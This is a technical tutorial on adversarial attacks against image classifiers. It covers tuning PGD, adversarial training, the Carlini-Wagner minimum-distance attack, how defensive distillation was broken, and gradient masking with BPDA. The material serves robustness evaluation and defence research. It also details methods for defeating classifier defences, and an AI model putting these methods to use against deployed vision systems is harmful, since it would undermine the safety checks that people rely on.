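With steps of 0.1, the attack keeps jumping back and forth over the weak spot and never lands in it. With steps of 0.04, it succeeds on the first step, but later steps move the image out of the weak spot, so a tester who checks only the last image will record a failure. Steps of 0.002 avoid overshooting, but the attack would need 16 of them to succeed.

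Networks trained on FGSM examples can behave in the same way. Mądry and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly, but 0.0% of seven-step PGD examples.

### Choosing the settings

| Mistake | What happens in the attack | What it looks like in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Too few steps, or steps too short | The run ends on the way to the worst point | Accuracy drops again when the tester doubles the steps |
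| Steps too long | The image jumps over the weak spot | The loss goes up and down, and FGSM does about as well as PGD |
| Too few restarts | Some runs get stuck at a harmless peak of the loss | Each new random start breaks more images |
| Checking only the last image | A successful run moves on to a failure | Extra steps sometimes raise accuracy |
| Unsuitable loss | The gradient rounds to zero | Many gradient entries are exactly 0, and the image barely moves |
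| Wrong pixel scale | The box is too large or too small | The largest change, measured on the final image, differs from ε |

Step size α and number of steps K should be chosen together, because a pixel can move at most αK. The box is 2ε wide and a random start may put a pixel at one edge, so if αK is less than 2ε, some pixels cannot reach the other edge. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2, which can move a pixel 14 units in a box 16 wide, and tested with 20 steps, which can move it 40. Hummel and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01 at every budget, so at ε = 0.15 their attack could move a pixel at most 0.2 in a box 0.3 wide. Their PGD accuracies at the larger budgets may therefore be somewhat too high.

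*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), which re-tested thirteen published defences, shows how much this can matter. One defence combined several networks trained to give diverse predictions. Its developers had reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, using PGD with ten steps of ε/10. Tramèr and colleagues kept the same model and budget and changed only the attack's settings, one after another.

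| Setting changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (10 steps of ε/10) | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |

Increasing the number of steps beyond 250 made no further difference. There was already a sign of a problem in the original results, where the basic iterative method did better than PGD, although the two differ only in where they start. Ten steps of ε/10 can only just reach the edge of the box from its centre and cannot cross from one side to the other, so the random start put PGD at a disadvantage here.

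The simplest check is to double the number of steps and see whether the model misclassifies more images. Carlini and colleagues recommend this, along with plotting attack success against the number of steps to check that the curve levels off. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect an attack with a step size of 1 to need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps, although one group found a case that needed a million.

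A loss curve that has levelled off does not prove that PGD has found the highest loss possible within the budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes. The loss usually stopped rising after a few steps, at a value below the best they could reach by other means, so a tester should vary the step size too. In a larger comparison, they tried step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 defended models, and ε/4 with some momentum carried over from earlier steps was most often the best. Their own variant, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size automatically, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) is one recent paper that uses it.

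The best step size also depends on the budget ε. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* retunes the step size for each ε, since a smaller budget usually needs smaller steps.

Restarts help when the loss has several peaks. If one random start breaks an image with probability 0.2, a single run fails 80% of the time, and ten runs all fail 11% of the time. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a case where restarts mattered much more than steps. Increasing the steps to 100 lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside tester then used 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and measured 52.9% accuracy on 1,000 of the test images. Few people have the compute for 1,000 restarts, but Carlini and colleagues report that ten or more starting points are effective.

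Hummel and colleagues repeated their attack at ε = 0.15 from five random starts and got accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%. Accuracy therefore barely changes between runs, but the model might have classified a different 32% of the images correctly in each one. Measuring how much the restarts add requires counting the images that the model classifies correctly in all five runs.

The loss needs attention as well. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

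(p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ pᵢ·∇zᵢ

where z stands for the logits, p for the probabilities, and the sum runs over the wrong classes i. If the network is extremely confident, p_y is almost 1 and every other pᵢ is almost 0, so both terms vanish. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence whose largest logit was typically near 0 and whose other logits were near −200. The wrong classes then have probabilities of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, and PGD stays where it is. Dividing the logits by a large constant brought accuracy down only from 24% to 18%. When Tramèr and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy with a loss fitted to the way this model chose its labels, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

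A common substitute is the margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct logit, which Carlini and Wagner proposed for their own attack. It is positive exactly when the label is wrong, and it does not flatten out when the network is confident. In results tables, "CW" often means PGD with this loss and a fixed budget rather than the minimum-distance attack. Another option is to target each wrong class in turn. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence with a reported accuracy of 57%. They first reduced its accuracy to below 20% by removing some numerically unstable operations and using the margin loss. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and accepted a success at any step, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

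A reasonable first test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 uses 100 steps of size 2/255 and ten random starts, with both losses. If doubling the step size, the number of steps or the number of starts noticeably lowers accuracy, the test is not finished.

### Training against PGD

PGD became important because Mądry and colleagues also used it to train networks. Their min-max formula combines an inner search for the most damaging change δ with an outer adjustment of the weights, and they use PGD for the inner search. For each batch, they replace the training images with PGD examples made against the current weights, then update the weights to lower the loss on those examples. Each image gets one random start per pass through the data. Restarts would add little, since the image gets a new start on the next pass.

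If the largest loss anywhere in the box is below log 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half at every point in the box, so no permitted change can alter the predicted label. PGD finds only a lower bound on that largest loss, so a low loss on PGD examples does not guarantee this.

Mądry and colleagues trace min-max problems of this kind back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s, and two papers from 2015 had already applied one to neural networks, with single-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues had tried training on iterative examples on ImageNet without any benefit, and suspected that their network was too small. The experiments of Mądry and colleagues support this suspicion, at least on smaller datasets. Their smallest networks classified well after ordinary training, but assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD. On CIFAR-10,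 making the network ten times wider raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

PGD training with seven attack steps takes about eight forward and backward passes per weight update, instead of one. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which brought PGD training to ImageNet, used 53 machines with one GPU each. PGD training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and about eight points less with PGD training.

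The weight update may not reduce the maximum loss, even when it is computed at a worst-case δ. Mądry and colleagues relied on Danskin's theorem, which says that if a single δ maximizes the loss, the gradient of the loss at that δ is also the gradient of the maximum. They concluded that an update at any worst-case δ lowers the maximum. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed with a counterexample that this conclusion can fail when several values of δ maximize the loss.

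For example, suppose δ₁ and δ₂ both give the maximum loss, and the gradients with respect to two weights are (1, 2) at δ₁ and (1, −1) at δ₂. A small step against the first gradient lowers the loss at δ₁. But the dot product of the two gradients is 1 − 2 = −1, so the same step raises the loss at δ₂, and therefore the maximum loss. Reducing only the first weight would have lowered the loss at both. Latorre and colleagues developed a method that looks for such common directions. It did better than PGD training early on, but PGD training still performs better on networks with the usual components, and they say current theory cannot explain why.

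Adversarial training also lacks a general guarantee of convergence. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating between the best attack and the best response to it may never converge, even for a linear classifier. The case for PGD training is therefore mostly experimental.

### The results of 2017

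For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained the wide network with seven steps of size 2 at ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. They attacked it first with its own gradients, then with examples made on two substitute networks. One substitute was trained in the same way, and the other was a copy with ordinary training.

| Attack | Gradients from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
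| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD with margin loss, 30 steps | The network itself | 46.8% |
| FGSM | A second PGD-trained network | 67.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A second PGD-trained network | 64.2% |
| FGSM | An ordinary network | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An ordinary network | 86.0% |

The ordinary wide network was only 3.5% accurate under 20-step PGD, so 45.8% was a large advance in 2017, though the network that achieved it still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Newer networks on the RobustBench leaderboard reach accuracies of nearly 70% or more at this budget.

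The seven-step rows show how much PGD depends on access to the network's gradients. It lowers the network's accuracy by 37 percentage points with the network's own gradients, 23 points with those of a similarly trained substitute, and about one point with those of an ordinary substitute. A tester who had tried only the ordinary substitute would have thought the network almost perfectly robust.

Keeping a network's weights secret protects ordinarily trained networks much less than PGD-trained ones. PGD examples made on one small, ordinarily trained network reduced another's accuracy to 6.6%, close to the 1.2% left by a white-box attack. PGD training therefore makes transfer harder and the choice of substitute network more important.

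The MNIST network, trained with 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3, looked far better.

| Steps | Runs per image | Accuracy, own gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Clean accuracy was 98.8%, and FGSM lowered it only to 95.6%. Examples made on a second PGD-trained network, using the strongest settings in the table, lowered it to 95.7%. Between the first row and the last, the error rate on attacked images rose by more than half, from 6.8% to 10.7%, purely because the attack ran longer and more often.

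Mądry and colleagues also invited others to attack the MNIST network without seeing its weights. On the *mnist challenge* (2017) leaderboard, the initial entry used an ordinary network as a substitute and reduced accuracy to 96.08%. PGD against three adversarially trained copies reduced it to 93.54%, and the best attack listed, which used a trained generator of adversarial examples, reduced it to 92.76%.

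### Is PGD a universal first-order attack?

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would find much higher losses than PGD does, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all first-order attacks.

For their main evidence, they took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the box until the loss stopped rising. The peaks were about as far apart as random points in the box, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. This was true for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks.

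Because none of the 100,000 starts produced an outlier, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 would for that image. This is strong evidence about random restarts but weaker evidence about other attacks, because a cleverer search might find a small, high peak that random starts almost never reach. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that such peaks may exist. Restarts can still help when the losses are similar, because a small difference in loss can decide the label of an image close to the decision boundary. On MNIST, using 20 runs instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

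The conjecture has held up well on the CIFAR-10 network. Croce and Hein ran four attacks with different designs against a released version, and its accuracy fell from 87.14% on clean images to 44.04%. After three years of work on better attacks, this was less than two percentage points below its accuracy under 20-step PGD.

The conjecture has held up less well elsewhere. Many defences, including the ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested, change the loss surface in ways that the 2017 experiment did not cover. Even 250 steps and three runs of PGD left the ensemble with 7% accuracy. An attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original then reduced this to 0%. On the MNIST network, Croce and Hein's two PGD variants each left 90.57% accuracy, while Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, left 88.56%.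 This does not contradict the conjecture, which concerns only attacks that use gradients, but a real attacker can use other methods.

The MNIST network is also much weaker outside the L∞ box. Mądry and colleagues reported that it kept good accuracy against PGD even at an L2 budget of 4.5, but *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) found it highly susceptible to both L2 and L0 changes. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer had become a set of thresholds that output zero for any pixel that is dark enough. Adding 0.3 to a very dark pixel does not get it over the threshold. An attacker with an L2 or L0 budget can change a few pixels by much more than 0.3, but the gradient below the threshold is zero, so it doesn't steer PGD toward those changes.

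*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) describes the resulting loss surface as a step function and shows two cases where gradient-free attacks found adversarial examples in directions at right angles to the one PGD had explored. Under L2 PGD, the network scored higher than one trained against L2 attacks.

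## Running the Carlini-Wagner attack: finding the smallest change

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label, so it doesn't need a perturbation budget as PGD does. Carlini and Wagner built a version for each of the L2, L0 and L∞ norms. This section starts with the L2 version because the L0 version runs it repeatedly and the L∞ version reuses most of its parts.

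### Building the L2 attack

Like the L-BFGS attack, this one replaces the condition on the label with a term that an optimizer can lower:

minimize ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared L2 length of the change. The function f must be zero or less exactly when the network assigns the target class t. Carlini and Wagner chose a difference between logits:

f(x′) = max(highest other logit − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

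The cat picture has logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for frog, so f is 1.0 if the target is dog. When the logits reach 1.4, 1.6 and 0.1, dog leads by 0.2 and, with κ = 0, f is 0. A larger lead would not lower f further, so the optimizer can then reduce the total only by making the change to the picture smaller.

The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target class must lead. With κ = 1, f is −0.2 at those logits and keeps falling until dog leads by 1. Testers set κ to 0 to measure the smallest change. *DASH* (2025), a paper on combining attacks, describes this as the usual choice.

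The constant c multiplies f here, whereas in the L-BFGS attack it multiplied the length of the change, so raising c has the opposite effect. If c is too small, the label stays the same, and if it is too large, the change is longer than necessary.

The pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. The attack handles this by a change of variables. It gives each pixel a new variable v, which can take any value, and computes the pixel as

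½(tanh(v) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel is always valid. A pixel of 0.6, for example, corresponds to a v of about 0.20. A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite v, so the code rescales the formula slightly.

Carlini and Wagner tried two simpler ways of keeping pixel values in range. Clipping the pixels after every step can interfere with optimizers that use momentum. Clipping inside the objective creates flat spots, where a pixel that has gone out of range has no gradient to bring it back. On MNIST, clipping inside the objective made the changes about 18% larger than the tanh method did, but clipping after every step made them about 2% smaller, so the tanh formula is convenient but not essential.

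The full procedure for one image and one target class is as follows.

1. Convert the pixels to the variables v and choose a starting value for c, such as 0.01.
2. Run Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each variable, for up to 10,000 steps. Keep the shortest change that produces the target label.
3. If the run succeeded, lower c. If it failed, raise c.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 as a binary search, for 9 to 20 rounds.
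5. Round every pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255 and check the label again.
6. If rounding has undone the attack, adjust one pixel value at a time until the target label returns.

Carlini and Wagner found equally good solutions with plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam, but Adam was much faster. Adam can still get stuck in a poor solution, so they suggest running the attack from several random points near the original image, each no farther away than the closest adversarial example found so far.

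The search over c takes most of the time, but it is needed because no single value suits every image. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran the attack on MNIST and found that the best c ranged from about 0.0005 to 32 across images. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger values. Carlini and Wagner aim for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds. The resulting change was within 5% of the smallest achievable length in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

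An untargeted version replaces f with the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. Carlini and Wagner consider it faster but often less accurate than attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result.

### The four-pixel classifier again

The classifier from the FGSM section has w = (4, −2, 2, −1) and gives its image a score of 0.7. In a model with two classes, this score is the difference between the two logits, so with κ = 0 the attack minimizes

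‖δ‖² + c·max(0.7 + w·δ, 0)

While the score is positive, the gradient of this expression is 2δ + c·w, which is zero at δ = −(c/2)w. Since w·w is 25, the score at that point is 0.7 − 12.5c. The score reaches zero at c = 0.056, where δ is −0.028w. If c is smaller, the attack stops before the boundary, and if c is larger, the minimum stays on the boundary, because going past it lengthens δ without lowering f.

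| Attack | Change to the four pixels | Largest component | L2 length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | (−0.112, 0.056, −0.056, 0.028) | 0.112 | 0.14 | 0 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.078 | (−0.078, 0.078, −0.078, 0.078) | 0.078 | 0.156 | 0 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0.3 | (−0.16, 0.08, −0.08, 0.04) | 0.16 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The Carlini-Wagner change is proportional to the weights, so it alters the first pixel most. FGSM at ε = 0.1 makes a change of length 0.2, which is 43% longer than the Carlini-Wagner change, but its largest component is smaller. Part of the extra length comes from overshooting the boundary. Even at the smallest ε that works, the FGSM change is longer in L2 and smaller in L∞, so which attack makes the smaller change depends on the norm.

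With κ = 0.3, the score must fall by 1.0 instead of 0.7. This requires c to be at least 0.08 and increases the length of the change from 0.14 to 0.2. FGSM at ε = 0.1 makes a change of the same length but lowers the score only to −0.2.

With κ = 0, the attacked image lies right on the boundary, so rounding its pixel values can undo the attack. Rounding can change each pixel by up to 1/510, and this score by up to 0.018 in either direction. Here the four pixels round to 124, 142, 88 and 135, the score becomes −0.008, and the attack still works. Earlier attacks made such large changes that rounding seldom affected the result.

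### Why logit differences work better than cross-entropy

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f, including the cross-entropy loss that earlier attacks had used. With random targets on MNIST, cross-entropy and the logit difference always succeeded, but cross-entropy needed changes that were 25% larger on average. Three objectives built directly on the probabilities failed on about half of the targets.

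The attack keeps c fixed while the image changes, so for one value to work throughout a run, the distance term and f must keep roughly the same relative weight. Logits make this possible because they change almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, whereas probabilities follow an S-shaped curve, nearly flat around the original image and steep near the decision boundary.

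For cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to move the image at all is therefore about half a million times too large near the boundary. The distance term has little effect there, and the optimizer takes whichever route changes the label fastest.

In the four-pixel classifier, the gradient of the score is w everywhere, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the wrong class's probability falls. If the score were 14 instead of 0.7, the cross-entropy gradient would be less than a millionth the size of w.

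Rony and colleagues point out a second problem, which is that cross-entropy has no upper limit and can dominate the total. Suppose the four-pixel attack raises the loss for the correct class instead of lowering the score. At c = 0.112 it stops exactly on the boundary, but at twice that c the change has length 0.47, more than three times the length needed. With the logit difference, the length is 0.14 at both values of c.

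Some papers write the objective so loosely that a reader could make this mistake. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026), which presents a method for detecting adversarial examples from a chip's power consumption, gives the objective as a difference between the model's outputs F. In Carlini and Wagner's notation, F means the probabilities, and the objective computed from them succeeded on only 44% of random targets. Anyone implementing the attack should check that the code computes the objective from the values before the softmax.

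### Separate loops for L0 and L∞

The L0 norm counts changed pixels, and a count has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner use their L2 attack to exclude pixels one at a time. After each run, they estimate each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by the gradient of f with respect to that pixel. They reset the pixel that contributed least to its original value, freeze it, and run the L2 attack again on the rest. When the attack fails, they keep the solution from the previous round.

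In the four-pixel example, the contributions after the first round are 0.448, 0.112, 0.112 and 0.028. The loop freezes the fourth pixel first, then the second and third, and ends by lowering only the first pixel, by 0.175. On a deep network, the loop may miss a smaller set of pixels because it never unfreezes a pixel.

The L∞ norm is hard to minimize by gradient descent because it depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the gradient of the norm shrinks only the first. The second can then grow larger than the first, and the optimizer swings back and forth between the two. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on the amount by which each change exceeds a threshold τ. They start with τ = 1 and multiply it by 0.9 after each round in which all the changes are below it. For the four-pixel image, 24 reductions bring τ to 0.080. The next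 would take it below 0.078, the smallest L∞ change that works, so the loop stops.

Both loops start with a tiny c and double it until the attack succeeds. Each round begins from the previous round's solution, which avoids most of the computation.

### The comparison of 2016

Carlini and Wagner tested targeted attacks on undefended networks, using 1,000 images from each of three datasets. For FGSM and the iterative method, they searched for the smallest ε that produced the target label, so a failure means no ε worked. The table gives results for random targets, with the mean L∞ distance calculated over successful attacks only.

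| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42%, distance 0.26 | 51%, distance 0.029 | 2%, distance 0.064 |
| Iterative method | 100%, distance 0.19 | 100%, distance 0.014 | 99%, distance 0.01 |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 100%, distance 0.16 | 100%, distance 0.013 | 100%, distance 0.006 |

FGSM did badly because a single direction rarely leads to one particular class out of 10, let alone out of 1,000. The iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, came close to the Carlini-Wagner attack in success and distance, and found slightly smaller changes with the easiest target on CIFAR-10 (0.0078 against 0.0092). The L∞ results therefore show a large advantage from taking many steps and only a small one from the rest of the Carlini-Wagner design.

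The advantage was clearer in the other norms. DeepFool is an untargeted attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. It needed an average L2 change of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 0.17 and 0.32. For random targets, the Carlini-Wagner attack's L2 distances were 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. Its L0 version changed 16 MNIST pixels on average, compared with at least 45 for the earlier Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which selects influential pixels and changes them a few at a time.

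Finding these smaller distances took more computing time. Carlini and Wagner reported that their L2 and L∞ attacks were 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than the iterative method. No attack took more than a few minutes per image. That would not deter an attacker, but it is a burden for anyone testing thousands of images. Rony and colleagues needed more than 35 hours on one graphics card to run the L2 attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

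### The defeat of defensive distillation

The attack became well known because it broke defensive distillation, a defence that had seemed almost perfect. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that their method cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. The method could protect any ordinary classifier and required training only one extra network.

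Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same shape. The first learns from the usual labels, but with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. It then assigns probabilities to every training image, such as 80% "seven" and 20% "one" for an ambiguous digit. The second network learns to reproduce these probabilities, also with its logits divided by T. After training, T returns to 1. The softer labels were meant to discourage overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie.

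Carlini and Wagner found a different reason for the low success rate. During training, the second network's logits are divided by T, so it has to learn logits about T times as large to give confident answers. When the network is used, the logits are no longer divided. With T = 100, the average total size of the logits for an image rose from 5.8 to 482.

Multiplying the cat picture's logits by 100, for example, gives 200, 100 and 10. The probability of "cat" then rounds to exactly 1 and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, as it does for any extremely confident network. Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and believed this protected the network. But this is a case of gradient masking. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change their order, so every image keeps its label and every adversarial example still works.

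The earlier attacks failed for several reasons:

- **L-BFGS and DeepFool** had no gradient to follow. L-BFGS worked again once Carlini and Wagner gave it the logit difference as its objective, or divided the logits by T.
- **JSMA** failed in the same way when it used probabilities. The version that used logits failed because it gave equal weight to all logits, including those of classes too unlikely to matter, and distillation magnified this error.
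- **FGSM** also met zero gradients, but still failed after the division by T. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Carlini and Wagner's three attacks succeeded on 100% of images on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They concluded that distillation had added almost no robustness. That conclusion is fair for MNIST, where the average L2 distance for random targets rose only from 1.76 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, a real increase but still far from the near-immunity that the original success rates suggested.

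In the original work on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at temperature T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, which looked like growing robustness. Carlini and Wagner trained networks across the same range and found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example their L2 attack could find. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Papernot and colleagues later extended defensive distillation to deal with its numerical instabilities.

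Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tried them on the distilled one. The distilled network may still correctly classify an example that only just crosses the first network's boundary, so they raised κ to push the examples further into the wrong class. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, the share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. Transfer to a distilled network reached 100% at κ = 40.

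They recommend this test for any new defence, since it still works when a defence blocks gradients completely. But a larger κ requires a larger change, so the tester should report the distance as well. κ also has no fixed meaning across networks, since a lead of 20 is very large when logits are around 5 but modest when they are in the hundreds.

### Faster and stronger minimum-distance attacks

Later attacks avoid the search over c. Rony and colleagues introduced Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which keeps the changed image on a sphere around the original. At each step, DDN moves the image along the cross-entropy gradient, which it rescales to a set length so that only the gradient's direction matters. DDN shrinks the sphere's radius by 5% if the image is already adversarial and expands it by 5% otherwise. The radius soon oscillates around the distance to the boundary. The table compares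 untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Attack | Time | Success | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 values of c, up to 10,000 steps each | 35 hours | 100% | 0.47 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 1 value of c, up to 100 steps | 5 minutes | 100% | 0.99 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 10 minutes | 99.6% | 0.38 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 99 minutes | 100% | 0.36 |

On an ordinary MNIST network, the full Carlini-Wagner attack found slightly smaller changes than DDN, 1.40 against 1.42. But on the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, DDN found smaller changes, with a mean distance of 1.84 against 2.08. At an L2 budget of 1.5, that network's accuracy was 73.0% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, 69.9% under DDN, and 67.3% when Rony and colleagues kept the best result for each image from those two attacks and DeepFool. Testing with the Carlini-Wagner attack alone would therefore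 have overstated the network's accuracy at that budget by at least 5.7 percentage points.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is a broader comparison of 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each allowed 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An implementation scores 100 if, for every image, it matches the smallest distance found by any of them. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack scored about 96 in three software libraries, close to the best score of 98.9, but only 85 and 65 in two others. On a network with strong adversarial training, its scores ranged from 69 to 96. Testers who report using "the Carlini-Wagner attack" should therefore name the library and settings.

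The L∞ version did much worse. Its average score on CIFAR-10 was 62.5, slightly below FGSM's 62.9, while Auto-PGD with a search over budgets scored 97.5. The limit on passes put this attack at a disadvantage because it was designed to run for tens of thousands of steps, but few testers would want to run that many when PGD does better with far fewer.

In the most recent work, *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combine attacks from a pool of seven minimum-distance methods. The pool includes DDN and a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its own budget, but not the Carlini-Wagner attack. They choose combinations on 17 defended models, then compare them on 13 other models with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks from Croce and Hein.

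At AutoAttack's usual L2 budgets, their combination reduced accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did on all 13 models. On one ImageNet model, it reduced accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. At the usual L∞ budgets, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13, although the average difference was 0.2 percentage points. Their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so a defence that hides its gradients could still appear more robust than it is.

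### Choosing between this attack and PGD

PGD is better for a fixed L∞ budget, large test sets and adversarial training. A minimum-distance attack is better for measuring how far each image is from failure, particularly in L2, or for comparing models across many budgets. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking as the L2 budget varied.

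For new measurements of L2 distance, DDN or a combination of newer attacks is faster than the original Carlini-Wagner attack and usually at least as strong. The original is still useful for comparison with older results and for testing transfer, since κ can be set to produce high-confidence examples. It is also still used regularly. For example, Paul and Zuzak tested their detector on all three versions, along with FGSM and PGD.

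The table separates the full attack from PGD with the same loss, since papers call both of them "CW".

| | Full Carlini-Wagner attack | PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester fixes | The required lead, κ | The budget, ε |
| What keeps the change small | A distance term, balanced by c | Projection onto the permitted region |
| Usual norm | L2 | L∞ |
| Main result | A distance for each image | Accuracy at ε |

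*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026), for example, uses L∞ distances and introduces "CW" as an answer to the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy. That description fits the Carlini-Wagner loss better than the search for the smallest change. The loss alone can make a large difference. Cinà and colleagues found that one library's Auto-PGD scored 97 on ImageNet in L∞, while the original code scored 39. The library used a rescaled logit difference by default and the original used cross-entropy, although other differences may have contributed.

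If a table gives an accuracy for "CW" at 8/255 in L∞, it most likely refers to PGD with this loss. If it gives a success rate of 100% and no budget, it probably refers to the full attack. That success rate means little without the distances, because almost any working attack should succeed on every image when there is no limit on the change. Cinà and colleagues treat a lower rate as a sign that the attack was set up incorrectly.

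## Checking that a failed attack means a robust model

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and PGD finds adversarial examples for 400 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 50%, but it may be much lower, because PGD may have missed adversarial examples for some of the other 500. If a second attack succeeds on 100 of these, the bound falls to 40%. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it, so adding attacks can never raise the bound.

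A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof, but most robustness figures rest only on failed attacks. For some specially trained networks, software can verify that no change within the budget alters the label. One such MNIST network had a verified accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3, and Croce and Hein's attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. However, they found in 2020 that networks with such guarantees could not yet compete with adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

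### Three kinds of gradient masking

An attack that follows gradients can fail because the gradients are useless, even though adversarial examples exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, which followed directly from their design and took three forms.

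**Shattered gradients** occur when part of the defence has no derivative, or a wrong one. Suppose the four-pixel classifier from the FGSM section first rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. The image (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5) still scores 0.7. Rounding removes any tiny change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. But rounding doesn't alter the attacked image from that section, (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6), either, and it still scores −0.2.

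To find it, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). He runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input. The gradient then has the same signs as before, and FGSM succeeds. He should make this substitution only on the backward pass, because when Athalye and colleagues made it on both passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely.

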